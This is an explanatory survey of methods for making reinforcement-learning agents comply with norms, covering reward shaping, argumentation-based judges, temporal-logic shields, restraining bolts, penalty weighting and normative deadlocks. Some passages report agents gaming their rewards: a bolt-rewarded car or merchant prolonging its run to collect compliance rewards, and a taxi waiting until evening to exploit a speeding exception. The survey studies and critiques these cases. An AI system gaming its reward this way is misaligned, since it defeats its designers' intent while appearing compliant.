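Earlier attempts to train ethical agents differed mainly in where the ethical signal came from. In 2018, Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin proposed ethics shaping, a form of reward shaping, which steers what an agent learns by adding an extra term to its reward. They derived this term from data on human behaviour. The designer doesn't have to write any rules, but the method assumes that most human behaviour is ethical. If hospital porters habitually leave trolleys in front of patients' doors, a robot that learns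 from them will do so too. Neufeld adds that there may not be enough human data for a given task and that nobody has proposed a way to verify that the data show ethical conduct.

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues also used human data in 2019, but they gave the agent separate policies for the task and for ethical behaviour. In their method, policy orchestration, a contextual bandit switches between the two. A contextual bandit is a simple learner that picks one of several options based on the current situation and gets feedback only on the option it picked. An observer can tell which policy is in control at any moment, but not why that policy chooses a particular action. They tested the method on the Pac-Man game with the ban on eating ghosts, where the normative supervisor later performed about as well. Both methods still allowed a few violations.

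Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead studied how to choose the weight. Their 2021 paper divides the problem into reward specification, which is deciding what to reward or punish, and ethical embedding, which is building those rewards into the environment so that the agent learns from them. It concentrates on embedding. The method uses convex hull value iteration, an algorithm that computes the best policies for all possible weights at once. From these it finds a weight w large enough that every policy maximising the combined reward is ethical and earns the most reward of any ethical policy. For the car at the junction, with a penalty of 1, any weight above 1 would do.

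Their proof assumes that an ethical policy exists, which in their 2022 paper means a policy that commits no violations. The two papers also derive the ethical reward from stated moral values, but Neufeld considers their account of norms too simple. In a related 2020 paper, a norm consists only of a condition, a deontic label such as "forbidden", an action and a penalty, and norms do not interact. The rule about turning right at a red light would not fit this format, because it is an exception to another rule. Neufeld contributed a way to specify the norms, in which the prover works out which actions deserve a penalty and the agent learns from the result by existing methods.

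### Advisers for different stakeholders

Norm-guided learning still requires someone to write a single normative system with its priorities and exceptions. Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO lets several parties contribute. It borrows from Jiminy, a moral adviser for artificial agents by Beishui Liao and colleagues, which represents each stakeholder by an "avatar", a set of rules that turns facts about the situation into arguments. Jiminy works out which actions are acceptable before the agent acts. In π-NoCCHIO, a judge built from the avatars evaluates the outcome afterwards and issues penalties, so the agent can learn from consequences that nobody could foresee.

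In Alcaraz's running example, an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road next to a nearly empty car park, and one norm forbids stopping on the road. The judge proceeds as follows:

1. It turns the raw state into facts, such as "stopped", "on the road" and "free parking within 40 metres".
2. Each avatar's constitutive norms turn these facts into arguments. The taxi company's avatar supplies "the vehicle is a taxi", which attacks the norm. The avatar for law enforcement supplies "there is a parking spot near", which attacks the taxi argument.
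3. The judge joins the arguments into one graph and computes which of them stand. An argument with no attackers stands, whatever it attacks falls, and an argument whose attackers have all fallen stands again.
4. If the norm stands and the agent has not complied with it, the judge issues a penalty of −1.

Nothing attacks the parking argument, so it is accepted and defeats the taxi argument. The norm therefore applies again, and the taxi receives −1. If there were no parking nearby, the taxi argument would defeat the norm and the taxi could stop without penalty. The judge evaluates each norm separately in this way and adds up the penalties.

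When two arguments attack each other, the judge applies a ranking of the stakeholders. If this doesn't settle the norm's status, the norm counts as defeated and the agent receives no penalty. That default favours the agent, which seems risky if a company with an interest in the outcome writes some of the arguments. Ranking law enforcement above the company could prevent this, but somebody has to choose the ranking, as Neufeld's designer had to choose the order of the rules.

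The avatars are needed only during training. The operator can remove them from the finished agent, which keeps a company's internal rules private. After an accident, the operator can reconnect them to find out which norms were in force.

### A margin for violations

The agent itself works much like Neufeld's, with one table for reward and one for violations. Alcaraz compares strict lexicographic selection with a version that allows a margin δ. In each state, δ-lexicographic selection finds the highest violation value, subtracts δ, keeps every action at or above the result, and takes the one with the highest reward. The thesis gives this example:

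| Action | Violation value | Reward value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Under strict selection, the agent picks a. With δ = 0.3 the cut-off is −0.3, so a and c remain and the agent picks c. With δ = 1 it picks b. Neufeld's threshold C is fixed, but this cut-off moves with the best action available, so it also leaves the agent some choice in states where every action is bad.

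The margin also helps when learning is unfinished. Two equally compliant actions may have estimates of 0.999 and 0.998, and strict selection then discards one of them over a meaningless difference. This could well matter for learners that estimate values with a formula, because their estimates rarely agree exactly.

But the margin applies to each decision, not to the whole run. An agent that faces the choice in the table ten times could accept an expected 0.2 violations each time, two in total, without ever exceeding a margin of 0.3. A designer who wants to limit violations over the whole run would have to keep a running count.

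Alcaraz tested both versions on a 10-by-10 grid, where a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a building. Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. The avatars for the taxi company and law enforcement supply exceptions, such as one for a taxi that is running late. The agents trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop, and Alcaraz then observed a run of each trained policy.

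In the basic version, the trained taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking a norm. It lost the other two because its state records time only in blocks of five steps, so it could not tell exactly when its service began. In a second version, which removed the time penalty before the pick-up, it earned the maximum of 140.5, again without violations. Part of its strategy was norm avoidance: it waited until evening, when a late taxi may speed. In a third version, the system reimposed the speed limit at random times despite the exception, as a human operator might, and the taxi learned to obey.

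The strict agent and the one with a margin did not differ in these three versions. A fourth map placed a small piece of pavement across a useful short cut. With δ = 1 the taxi drove over the pavement, committing one violation and earning more than the strict agent, which avoided it.

The results show that an agent can learn from a judge of this kind, at least on a map of a hundred cells with three norms and a few handwritten arguments for each. Alcaraz did not run the same tests with a single normative system or with a supervisor that filters actions, so the results cannot show whether using the stakeholders' arguments works better than either.

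## How are norms that extend over time enforced?

Norm-guided agents can plan ahead, but the prover that issues their penalties still evaluates only one action in one state. Many norms also depend on earlier events. Suppose a nurse asks the hospital robot for a medicine, and the robot must deliver it before the doctors' round. Whether the robot has broken this norm when the round begins depends on whether a nurse asked and whether the robot has delivered since, which its position doesn't show. The same problem arises with a standing duty, such as keeping a warning light on from entering an isolation ward until reaching the cleaning station, and with a duty to make amends, such as alerting a nurse some time after blocking a patient. In one of the Pac-Man tests, the designers worked around the problem by storing a lasting fact, "violated", by hand. Temporal logic offers a systematic way to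 record such history.

### Writing a deadline as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs, makes statements about sequences of states. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- ○p: p holds in the next state.
- p U q: q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before that.
- ◇p: p holds eventually.
- □p: p holds always.

Pnueli's logic describes infinite sequences, but training consists of episodes that end, so most work on norms uses LTLf, the version for finite sequences.

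*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of obligation. In the table, β is the trigger, α is what the agent must bring about and δ is the deadline.

| Obligation | Example | Formula for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Sound the horn (α) at every blind corner (β) | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance | After entering isolation (β), keep the light on (α) until the cleaning station (δ) | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
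| Achievement | After a request (β), deliver (α) before the round (δ) | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

The last formula is true of a run in which a nurse asks and the medicine then remains undelivered until the round begins. If the run ends before the round begins, the formula is false and the robot has violated nothing. Putting "¬" in front of any of these formulas makes it describe the runs that comply.

A program can translate every LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state based on the labels it reads at each step. The automaton for the delivery norm needs three states: "nothing owed", "delivery owed" and "broken". A request moves it from "nothing owed" to "delivery owed". From there, a delivery moves it back, and the start of the round moves it to "broken".

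The agent then learns over pairs of an ordinary state and an automaton state. A robot at the lift that owes a delivery is now in a different state from one that owes nothing, so the two can have different Q-values. The pairs satisfy the Markov assumption again because the automaton state records the part of the history that matters. However, the Q-table grows, since each further norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. In the worst case, an automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of its formula, but most norms have short formulas and small automata.

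### Two techniques from safety research

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses such automata to build a filter, called a shield, that enforces safety specifications. These state that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up after finitely many steps. The paper's example is a controller for a 100-litre water tank. The controller must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and it must keep each new valve setting for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out.

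Before training, a program combines the automaton for the specification with a rough model of the environment and treats the result as a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks an action. The program finds every position from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that lead to such positions. For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and none flow out.

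A shield would have blocked the car's turn into the one-way street, which the normative supervisor allowed. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, and a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe choice after the agent makes it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation during and after training, and that it blocks an action only when a violation could follow according to the rough model.

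Both proofs depend on the model covering everything the real environment can do. They also require a starting position from which the controller can win, so a shield of this kind has no answer when some violation is unavoidable. (Later, probabilistic shields remove actions whose chance of leading to a violation is too high.)

The restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, enforces norms through rewards. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) pairs each LTLf formula with a reward, which the agent receives whenever its run so far satisfies the formula. In one example, a robot at a party earns reward for serving people but cannot tell them apart, while the bolt has its own sensors and can detect who has received what and who is under age. The robot receives only the extra reward and the current state of the automaton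 that tracks the formulas. Ordinary Q-learning over the robot's states together with the automaton's then finds the policy with the highest combined reward.

One step in the proof of this result is doubtful because it assumes that, given the states of the agent and the automaton, the next readings of the bolt's sensors are independent of the current ones. This assumption fails in one of the paper's own tests, the video game Breakout, where the bolt required the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. The agent observed the ball and the paddle but not the bricks, and which bricks remain depends on which were there a moment ago. On a grid of 4 by 6 bricks, an agent that could shoot as well as move still learned to clear the columns in order after five minutes of training, so the method can work where the theorem does not strictly apply.

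### What LTL can and cannot express

Neither technique was designed for norms. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) examines how much of a normative system LTL can capture. Logicians had disagreed about this, partly because they understood the question differently.

One way LTL could express norms is to contain a formula for "p is obligatory when q" that is true of exactly the runs that comply. Neufeld and colleagues show that this is impossible. If a run complies, the formula is true of it. The formula's negation should mean "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so the negation is also true of this run, which is a contradiction. The proof needs only one obligation that some run complies with.

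The other meaning is that LTL can describe the compliant runs without containing a concept of obligation. For a single norm O(p | q), the formula □(q → p) is true of exactly the runs that obey it. LTL has no defeasible rules, so exceptions have to go into the condition, and the hospital's rule about corridors becomes □(¬carrying blood → ¬blocking). Writing such formulas by hand is tedious when many norms interact, so Neufeld and colleagues automate it. A program runs the prover on every combination of labels, much as the normative filter does, and marks a combination as bad if it leaves some duty unmet. It then writes a formula stating that no bad combination ever occurs.

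The prover handles the constitutive norms and permissions before the program writes any formula. In the merchant game, picking up wood counts as deforestation, which counts as harming the environment, but a merchant without any wood may take one piece. Another rule lets anyone who may pick up wood also cut it from a tree. The condition of that rule is itself a permission, which LTL cannot express, but the resulting formula needs to mention only trees, wood and the merchant's load.

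The published formula, however, is too strict because it lists only the labels that are present in a bad combination. If blocking a corridor is bad when the robot carries nothing, the formula includes □¬blocking, which also forbids blocking while carrying blood, even though that is permitted. Listing the absent labels too, as in □¬(blocking ∧ ¬carrying blood), would fix this.

Norms about actions are harder to handle because these formulas refer only to states. A second algorithm therefore describes each action by the change of state it causes, so cutting wood becomes "at a tree now, at cut wood next". But if a cell with cut wood lies next to a tree, walking from the tree to the wood fits the same description, so a ban on cutting wood also forbids that step.

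The most serious limit concerns contrary-to-duty norms, which pair a first duty, such as not to murder, with a second that applies if the first is violated, such as to murder gently. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish full compliance, in which the agent violates nothing, from weak compliance, in which fulfilling the second duty compensates for violating the first. They prove that the second duty is redundant under full compliance, because an agent that never murders never triggers the duty to murder gently. Under weak compliance, the first duty is generally redundant.

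They illustrated this with a "pacifist" merchant, who must avoid dangerous areas and must negotiate with the bandits if he enters one. Every way out of his home leads through danger. Under full compliance he can never leave, and under weak compliance his best route runs through two dangerous areas, although he could have avoided the second. With the normative supervisor, he made the intended journey: he crossed the one area he could not avoid, negotiated, and went round the second. Neufeld and colleagues picked by hand the routes that satisfy the LTL formulas, because the shielding software was still under development. The comparison therefore shows which routes the formulas allow, but no agent learned from them.

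### Rewarding compliance and penalising violations

The restraining bolt avoids this problem because it attaches a separate reward to each formula. A merchant who has lost the reward for staying out of danger can still earn the one for negotiating. But most norms are conditional, and □(β → α) is true as long as the trigger β never occurs. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop when pedestrians are at a crossing. If the bolt rewards the car for satisfying this rule, it earns rewards on every empty road and may learn to prolong its journey to collect more of them.

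The 2024 paper describes such a case. A merchant in a dangerous area can fight his way out, collect ore and perhaps wood, and sell them at the market. Each item earns 50 points when he collects it and 100 when he sells it. Taking wood is forbidden, and the bolt gives a reward of r for every step that complies. With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying the norm is worth more than taking the wood only if r exceeds 103.1. But he can also stay where he is and make 15 useless attempts to escape, collecting r each time, before a final penalty of 50. Obeying is worth more than this only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r produces the intended behaviour.

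That calculation assumes that the merchant loses only one payment of r by taking the wood. Under the original bolt, an "always" formula stays false once a run has violated it, so he would lose every later payment too. The lower limit then drops to about 22, and a reward of 40 would make obeying better than either alternative. At 40, however, he would still gain by making a few useless attempts to escape before setting off. The example therefore shows an incentive to delay, but it does not prove that every reward would create one.

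Neufeld and colleagues therefore reverse the incentive. Their normative restraining bolt attaches a penalty to each violation formula and adds no reward or penalty when no norm is in force. The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed "p is obligatory" as the claim that failing to do p leads to a sanction.

The automata must be adjusted for this change, because a run that has once satisfied a formula of the form "eventually a violation" satisfies it forever, and the agent would be penalized at every later step. After a violation of a punctual or achievement obligation, the automaton therefore returns to its initial state. After a violation of a maintenance obligation, it returns to its previous state, so the agent is penalized for each step at which it violates the obligation. Without this adjustment, the merchant who has to cross one dangerous area because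 of the map's layout would have no reason to avoid the next.

The designer represents a permission by adding a formula for the permitted case, with a reward equal to the penalty so that the two cancel. The formulas can also refer to actions directly, which makes it possible to distinguish felling a tree from walking past one.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the restraining bolt on the merchant's map, training for 5,000 episodes each time. The pacifist merchant received a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload his goods when attacked there. He unloaded in the area he had to cross and avoided the other. With a penalty of 100 for cutting wood and a reward of 100 for the permitted first piece, he cut exactly one piece. With a penalty of 50 for not reaching the market before sunset, he took a shorter and less profitable route. These results come from single journeys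 on one small map without chance events, and Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error.

### Computing the penalties

A year later, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, replaced the trial and error with an algorithm. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, and the paper won a distinguished paper award at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. In an ordered normative restraining bolt, every norm is a separate objective and the designer ranks the norms instead of pricing them. The algorithm finds the prices:

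1. It combines the MDP with the automata of all the violation formulas.
2. It runs convex hull value iteration, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did. Each policy that this finds gets a list of values, with one entry for the expected violations of each norm and one for the task reward.
3. It picks the policy that violates the top norm least, settling ties by the second norm and so on down the ranking.
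4. It uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the smallest total of weights r₁ + … + r_N at which the chosen policy scores higher than every other by some margin ε.
5. The agent learns by Q-learning with these weights as its penalties.

In the hospital robot example, the short corridor has the values (−0.1, 9), meaning a tenth of a violation per trip and an average reward of 9, and the long corridor has (0, 6). The long corridor ranks first. Step 4 then requires 6 ≥ 9 − 0.1r + ε, so r must be at least 30 + 10ε, which matches the robot's penalty threshold of 30.

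Neufeld and colleagues prove that if every state offers an action that is best for all the norms at once, some policy minimises the violations of each norm, counting later violations less. This condition fails when norms conflict, but they also prove that a policy that is best according to the ranking always exists. Every policy that is optimal for the computed weights is best in this sense. These results apply only to optimal policies, so they do not cover an agent that has not finished learning. In practice the program also checks the weights only from the states where an episode can begin.

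In the first test, the merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sunset and his second was to avoid danger. The computed weights were 15.5 for the first and 57.5 for the second. The second weight is larger presumably because the merchant already earns money by going to market, but the dangerous routes are more profitable. A norm's weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The trained merchant crossed the one dangerous area he had to cross and avoided the other. When he had only the norm against danger, he circled near his home until the episode ended.

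The algorithm found weights of 2.9 and 67.7 for the pacifist merchant, roughly half the hand-picked 5 and 120, and the merchant behaved the same way with either pair.

The agent keeps a separate Q-function for each norm, so an operator can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero when the agent adds up the values. Sometimes the linear programme has to run again, but the computationally intensive second step does not. In the test, cutting wood was forbidden with a weight of 88.1, and the permission to cut a first piece took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, cut wood at the second and left the rest.

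This works only for norms the agent has already trained on. The stored Q-values also describe an agent that keeps obeying the old norms, so choosing actions from a reduced sum gives a reasonable policy for the new set but not necessarily the best one.

The algorithm's main weakness is the time and memory it needs. The number of policies on the convex hull can grow exponentially with the number of states, and finding the two weights for the first test took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. Convex hull value iteration also uses the transition probabilities, which Q-learning was meant to avoid needing.

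### From tables to neural networks

The 2026 paper by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, drops the algorithm and also disputes the goal of a strict ranking. Such a ranking could keep a self-driving car in its garage for good, just as it kept the hospital robot in the store room. They prefer a policy that violates the top norm slightly more often if this greatly reduces violations of a lower one. (Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz had already weighed conflicting temporal norms against each other in 2018, with a method that needs a model of the environment.)

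Neufeld and colleagues search for the penalties by training agents with many combinations and scoring the results. The score is the average task reward plus a weighted sum of the compliance with each norm, where reward and compliance are each scaled to a maximum of 1. The weight is b for the lowest-ranked norms, b² for the next rank and so on. A very large b reproduces the strict ranking, and they chose b = 10. In one test with two conflicting norms, raising b above 10 barely improved compliance with the higher norm and made compliance with the lower one much worse.

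The search covered 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms, with five agents trained on each combination. A long training run takes about five hours, so the search for one of the harder sets takes about 2,500 hours on a single processor core. The best penalties may not be among those tried. On the merchant's map, the search found different weights from the 2025 algorithm, but they led to the same behaviour.

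The main tests used a Pac-Man maze of 5 by 18 cells with two ghosts. Besides the vegan norm, they included an achievement obligation to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, which conflicts with the vegan norm and ranks above it. A contrary-to-duty norm required Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating a ghost. The agents used either a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network, or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. The network's input included the automaton states. Each row of the table averages 20 trained agents over 10,000 games each.

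| Norms | Method | Missed the early meal, per game | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% |
| Early meal | PPO | 0.06 | – | 83% |
| Both | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% |
| Both | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% |
| Both, and stop after eating | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% |

An agent under both norms has to eat one ghost, and the PPO agent came close to eating exactly one. It ate more than one in 5.6% of games and almost always obeyed the stopping norm when that norm applied. This is better evidence on contrary-to-duty norms than the merchant's single journeys, though it covers only one easy duty in one game. The DQN agent handled the conflict badly, failing to eat a ghost in two games out of five and losing most of its games.

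Two earlier methods that plan with an abstract model of the game averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations of the vegan norm per game, compared with 0.005 and 0.009 for the new agents. The new agents trained on more games but did not need such a model.

Permissions worked less reliably. When Pac-Man was allowed to eat blue ghosts, the PPO agent ate an average of 0.73 per game, compared with 1.82 when it had no norms. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the agent's input features made the two ghosts hard to tell apart.

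DQN agents trained on images of the game learned the vegan norm and, less well, the early meal, but training failed whenever the two norms conflicted. The penalty for missing the meal arrives only when the score reaches 100, long after the choices that caused it, and meanwhile the agent is penalised for every ghost it eats. Even in these tests, the automata received exact labels from the game, so they did not have to recognise ghosts in the images.

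## What should the agent do when every action breaks a norm?

The Pac-Man agent that had to eat a ghost early in the game, but was not allowed to eat any, could not obey both norms. Such a conflict can come from the norms themselves or from the situation the agent is in. A designer needs to know which, because ranking the norms can resolve a conflict between them but cannot change the situation.

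Norms conflict when two rules apply at once and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a hospital tells its robots not to enter occupied rooms, but to enter when a patient calls for help. Without a ranking, the two rules block each other in defeasible deontic logic, so the prover derives neither duty and a robot that hears a call may go in or stay out. If the designer ranks the rule about calls higher, the prover derives only the duty to enter, and a robot that enters breaks no norm.

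A normative deadlock is a state in which every available action violates some norm. A single norm can produce one, as when scared ghosts close in on Pac-Man from both sides in the vegan game, where he is forbidden to eat them. Neufeld and colleagues proved that their whole theory of this game is consistent, and no other rule opposes the ban, so there are no conflicting norms to rank. Pac-Man may be able to choose only how he eats a ghost.

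In Plato's dilemma, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner when her child suddenly needs to go to hospital. The superiority relation cannot rank these duties, because it compares only rules that contradict each other, and these rules concern different actions. Neufeld leaves such cases to future work. Standard deontic logic does worse because it makes everything obligatory, which Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, call normative explosion. It combines the two duties into a duty to do both, which is impossible. Anything follows from an impossibility, and the logic also makes whatever follows from a duty obligatory, as in the gentle murder puzzle.

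### Scoring the lesser evil

When the prover rules out every action, the supervisor of 2021 gives each action a score. It adds the assumption that the action is obligatory and runs SPINdle again. SPINdle keeps a log that marks every rule as applied, defeated or discarded, where a discarded rule is one whose conditions do not hold. Rules that forbid the action now count as defeated, and the score is

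score(a) = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

Suppose three rules apply: two forbid going north, one forbids going east, and all three forbid stopping. North then scores 1 − 2 = −1, East scores 2 − 1 = 1 and Stop scores −3, so the supervisor returns East. If several actions share the highest score, the policy picks the one with the highest Q-value.

Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century author of the Indian Mīmāṃsā school, who discussed how to resolve conflicts among the commands of the Vedas. His economy principle prefers the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. In the Pac-Man tests, the scoring took 45.6 milliseconds on average, about forty times as long as an ordinary query, but the supervisor rarely needed it.

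The score counts rules, so a duty written as three rules weighs as much as three duties written as one rule each. It also relies on assumed obligations, which makes some norms awkward to write. To make Pac-Man stand still when he has to eat a ghost, the designers wrote a rule that an obligation to go north implies an obligation to eat the ghost there, and ranked it above the ban on eating ghosts. The score covers only the present step, so it cannot help the agent avoid the next deadlock.

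### Why the pacifist merchant fights

Norm-guided agents do look ahead, but in their original form they handle the deadlock itself badly. Neufeld shows this with the pacifist merchant, whose norms are:

- ⇒O ¬at danger
- at danger, attacked ⇒O negotiate
- attacked, unload →C negotiate

In this version of the game, every move must bring the merchant closer to the market. As before, he has to cross one dangerous area and can avoid a second. Once bandits attack him in the first area, he is in a deadlock, because any action he takes next breaks the norm against being there.

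| Action | Norms broken at this step | Penalty in training | Number of violations | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | Stay out of danger, negotiate | −1 | 2 | Keeps them |
| Unload | Stay out of danger | −1 | 1 | Loses them |
| Try to escape | Stay out of danger, negotiate | −1, and again if he fails | 2 | Keeps them |

Fighting and unloading both end the attack and earn the same penalty, so they have the same Q_N. The lexicographic learner then compares task rewards, which are higher if the merchant keeps his goods. When Neufeld trained him this way, he took the intended route but fought the bandits.

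Neufeld's remedy, violation counting, stores the number of violations for each state and action alongside the two sets of Q-values. In each state the agent

1. keeps the actions with the highest Q_N,
2. keeps those among them with the fewest violations at this step, and
3. takes the one with the highest task value Qₓ.

The first step leaves both fighting and unloading as options, and the second rules out fighting. After retraining, the merchant unloads in the area he has to cross and goes around the other area. The count requires no extra calls to the prover, because the run that determines the penalty also produces the count.

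### Breaking a norm now to avoid breaking it twice

Neufeld puts Q_N ahead of the count so that the agent considers the whole journey. The quantity it minimises is the expected non-compliance count of a policy π:

ENCC(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ (1 − compl(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

Here compl is 1 if the step at time t breaks no norm and 0 otherwise, so each non-compliant step adds γᵗ to the count. Neufeld proves that every maximally compliant policy, including the one the three steps produce, has the lowest possible count.

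This explains why the merchant on one of Neufeld's maps enters a dangerous area that he could avoid. The map has four such areas, and going round this one would force him through two others later. He unloads whenever bandits attack him. An agent that always took the action with the fewest immediate violations would go round the area and end up with more violations in total.

A good argument for the merchant's choice is that he breaks the same norm once instead of twice, and nothing else of moral importance seems to differ between the routes. If the norm exists to keep merchants away from violence, he also encounters less violence. An agent that refused to enter would avoid a violation for a few steps but do more harm to whatever the norm protects.

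The argument against him is that the norm forbids him to enter dangerous areas, which is different from asking him to keep the number of entries low, and at the fork he had a permitted action and did not take it. The difference hardly matters for a trade route, but suppose that Smith could murder Jones today and thereby avoid having to murder two people next week. Most people would say that he still ought not to murder Jones, but an agent that minimises the number of violations would do so.

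Deliberate violation also relies on a forecast, since the merchant's first violation is certain but the two later ones it is meant to prevent are predicted. The predictions were reliable because the map was fixed. If the bandits moved after training, he would break the norm without preventing the later violations. A violation report would not explain his choice, because it lists only the actions available at that step and those that break the fewest norms. The reader would see an avoidable violation but not the reason for it, which is in the Q-values.

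So whether the behaviour is acceptable depends on the norm, but Neufeld's algorithm treats all norms alike. A designer could instead use the supervisor to block voluntary violations of the most serious norms and let the agent minimise violations of the rest over the whole run.

### Testing the count by hand

Neufeld's conclusion that the trained policy minimises the expected total number of violations, with later ones discounted, is not quite right. The following check, which is not part of Neufeld's paper, shows this by working through the printed algorithm on invented cases.

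Suppose the merchant can take a one-step shortcut across land that is dangerous, private and a nature reserve, breaking three norms at once. The alternative is two steps across land that is only private, breaking one norm at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q_N is −1 for the shortcut and −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 for the alternative, so the agent takes the shortcut and commits three violations instead of two. The violation count cannot prevent this, because the first step of the algorithm has already discarded the alternative.

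The count matters only when two actions have exactly the same Q_N. Fighting and unloading are tied because both end the attack at once. If unloading left a 1% chance that the bandits would hold the merchant for one more step, its Q_N would be −1 − 0.01 × 0.9 = −1.009, against −1 for fighting, and he would fight again. Learned estimates of equal values also differ slightly, especially when the agent computes them from features or with a neural network. The margin that Alcaraz uses in π-NoCCHIO would help, because the agent would then treat nearly equal values as equal.

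A simpler repair would be to give a penalty of −1 for each violation instead of each non-compliant step. Fighting would then receive −2 and unloading −1, so the merchant would negotiate even with the 1% risk. The short cut would receive −3 and the alternative −1.9. Neufeld considers graded penalties but worries that they bring back the problem of choosing magnitudes. That worry applies if the designer grades violations by seriousness. Giving every violation the same penalty requires no judgement beyond that already used to count violations, and the overall scale makes no difference under lexicographic priority.

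Neither version can handle norms of unequal importance. In Plato's dilemma, going to dinner and going to the hospital each violate one duty, so the task reward would decide whether the child gets help. Neufeld suggests weighting violations as a possible extension.

### Paying to suspend a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz had already developed a method with weights. They write each norm as an LTL formula with a positive number that expresses its importance. Earlier planners looked for the policy most likely to satisfy all the formulas together. If the norms cannot all hold, that probability is zero for every policy, and the planner has no reason to prefer one to another. Kasenberg and Scheutz let the agent suspend norms for a price:

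1. A program translates each formula into an automaton.
2. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it.
3. If it suspends a norm, the automaton stays in its present state, as though the step had not happened, and the agent pays the norm's weight.
4. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost, discounting later payments, among those that satisfy the formulas apart from the suspended steps.

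They tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that looks after two rooms while a human wanders between them making messes. The norms have weights of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting someone who is speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot, and 40,000 for not letting a human come to harm. With only the cleaning norm, the robot could never comply permanently, because the human keeps making messes and the battery runs down. It suspended the norm long enough to recharge, then resumed cleaning.

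The other scenarios involve real trade-offs, and Kasenberg and Scheutz give the costs, with a discount factor of 0.99:

| Situation | What the robot does | Cost | Cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot dries up in three steps | Waits | 2.97 | 200 for vacuuming it |
| Broken glass, and the robot cannot warn the human | Vacuums the glass | 200 | At least 5,001 for leaving it one step |
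| Broken glass, and the human may be on the phone | Interrupts with a warning and leaves the glass | 103.96 | 200 for vacuuming it |

The 5,001 is 1 for the dirty floor plus 40,000 times the 12.5% chance that the human walks into the room at that step. In the last row, the interruption contributes only 3.96, which is 5 × 0.99 times the 80% chance that the human is still on the phone. The other 100 is the discounted total for a floor that stays dirty forever, 1 / (1 − 0.99).

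The discount factor therefore decides the last case. With 0.995 instead of 0.99, the permanently dirty floor would carry a penalty of 200 and the warning about 4, so the robot would vacuum the glass and damage itself. The norms are the same, and nobody would defend either choice by appealing to a half-percent difference in the discount factor. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether to discount the wrongness of later violations. Of their alternatives, a fixed time horizon is also short-sighted, and the average penalty per step ignores temporary violations.

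The weights make the robot's reasons easier to state than those of a policy with a single learned reward. But in this example they also imply that 200 instances of damage to the robot are as bad as one injured human, and someone has to choose that ratio. The time and memory the planner needs also grow exponentially with the number of norms, and Kasenberg and Scheutz ran it with at most four.

### Strict priorities and weights together

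A strict priority order needs no exchange rates between norms, since no number of broken dinner dates can outweigh a sick child. However, it can sacrifice a lower norm for a tiny gain in a higher one. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) combines priorities with weights. In answer set programming (ASP), a programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds the sets of statements, called answer sets, that satisfy them. An answer set may break a weak constraint, but it incurs a penalty that depends on the constraint's weight and level. The solver minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level first, then at the next level, and so on. Levels therefore work as strict priorities, and weights trade off norms only within a level.

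Their programs share a core in which the solver guesses, for every action, whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent performs it. Hard rules remove any combination in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent doesn't perform an obligatory action. A small penalty at the lowest priority level discourages the solver from adding unnecessary obligations.

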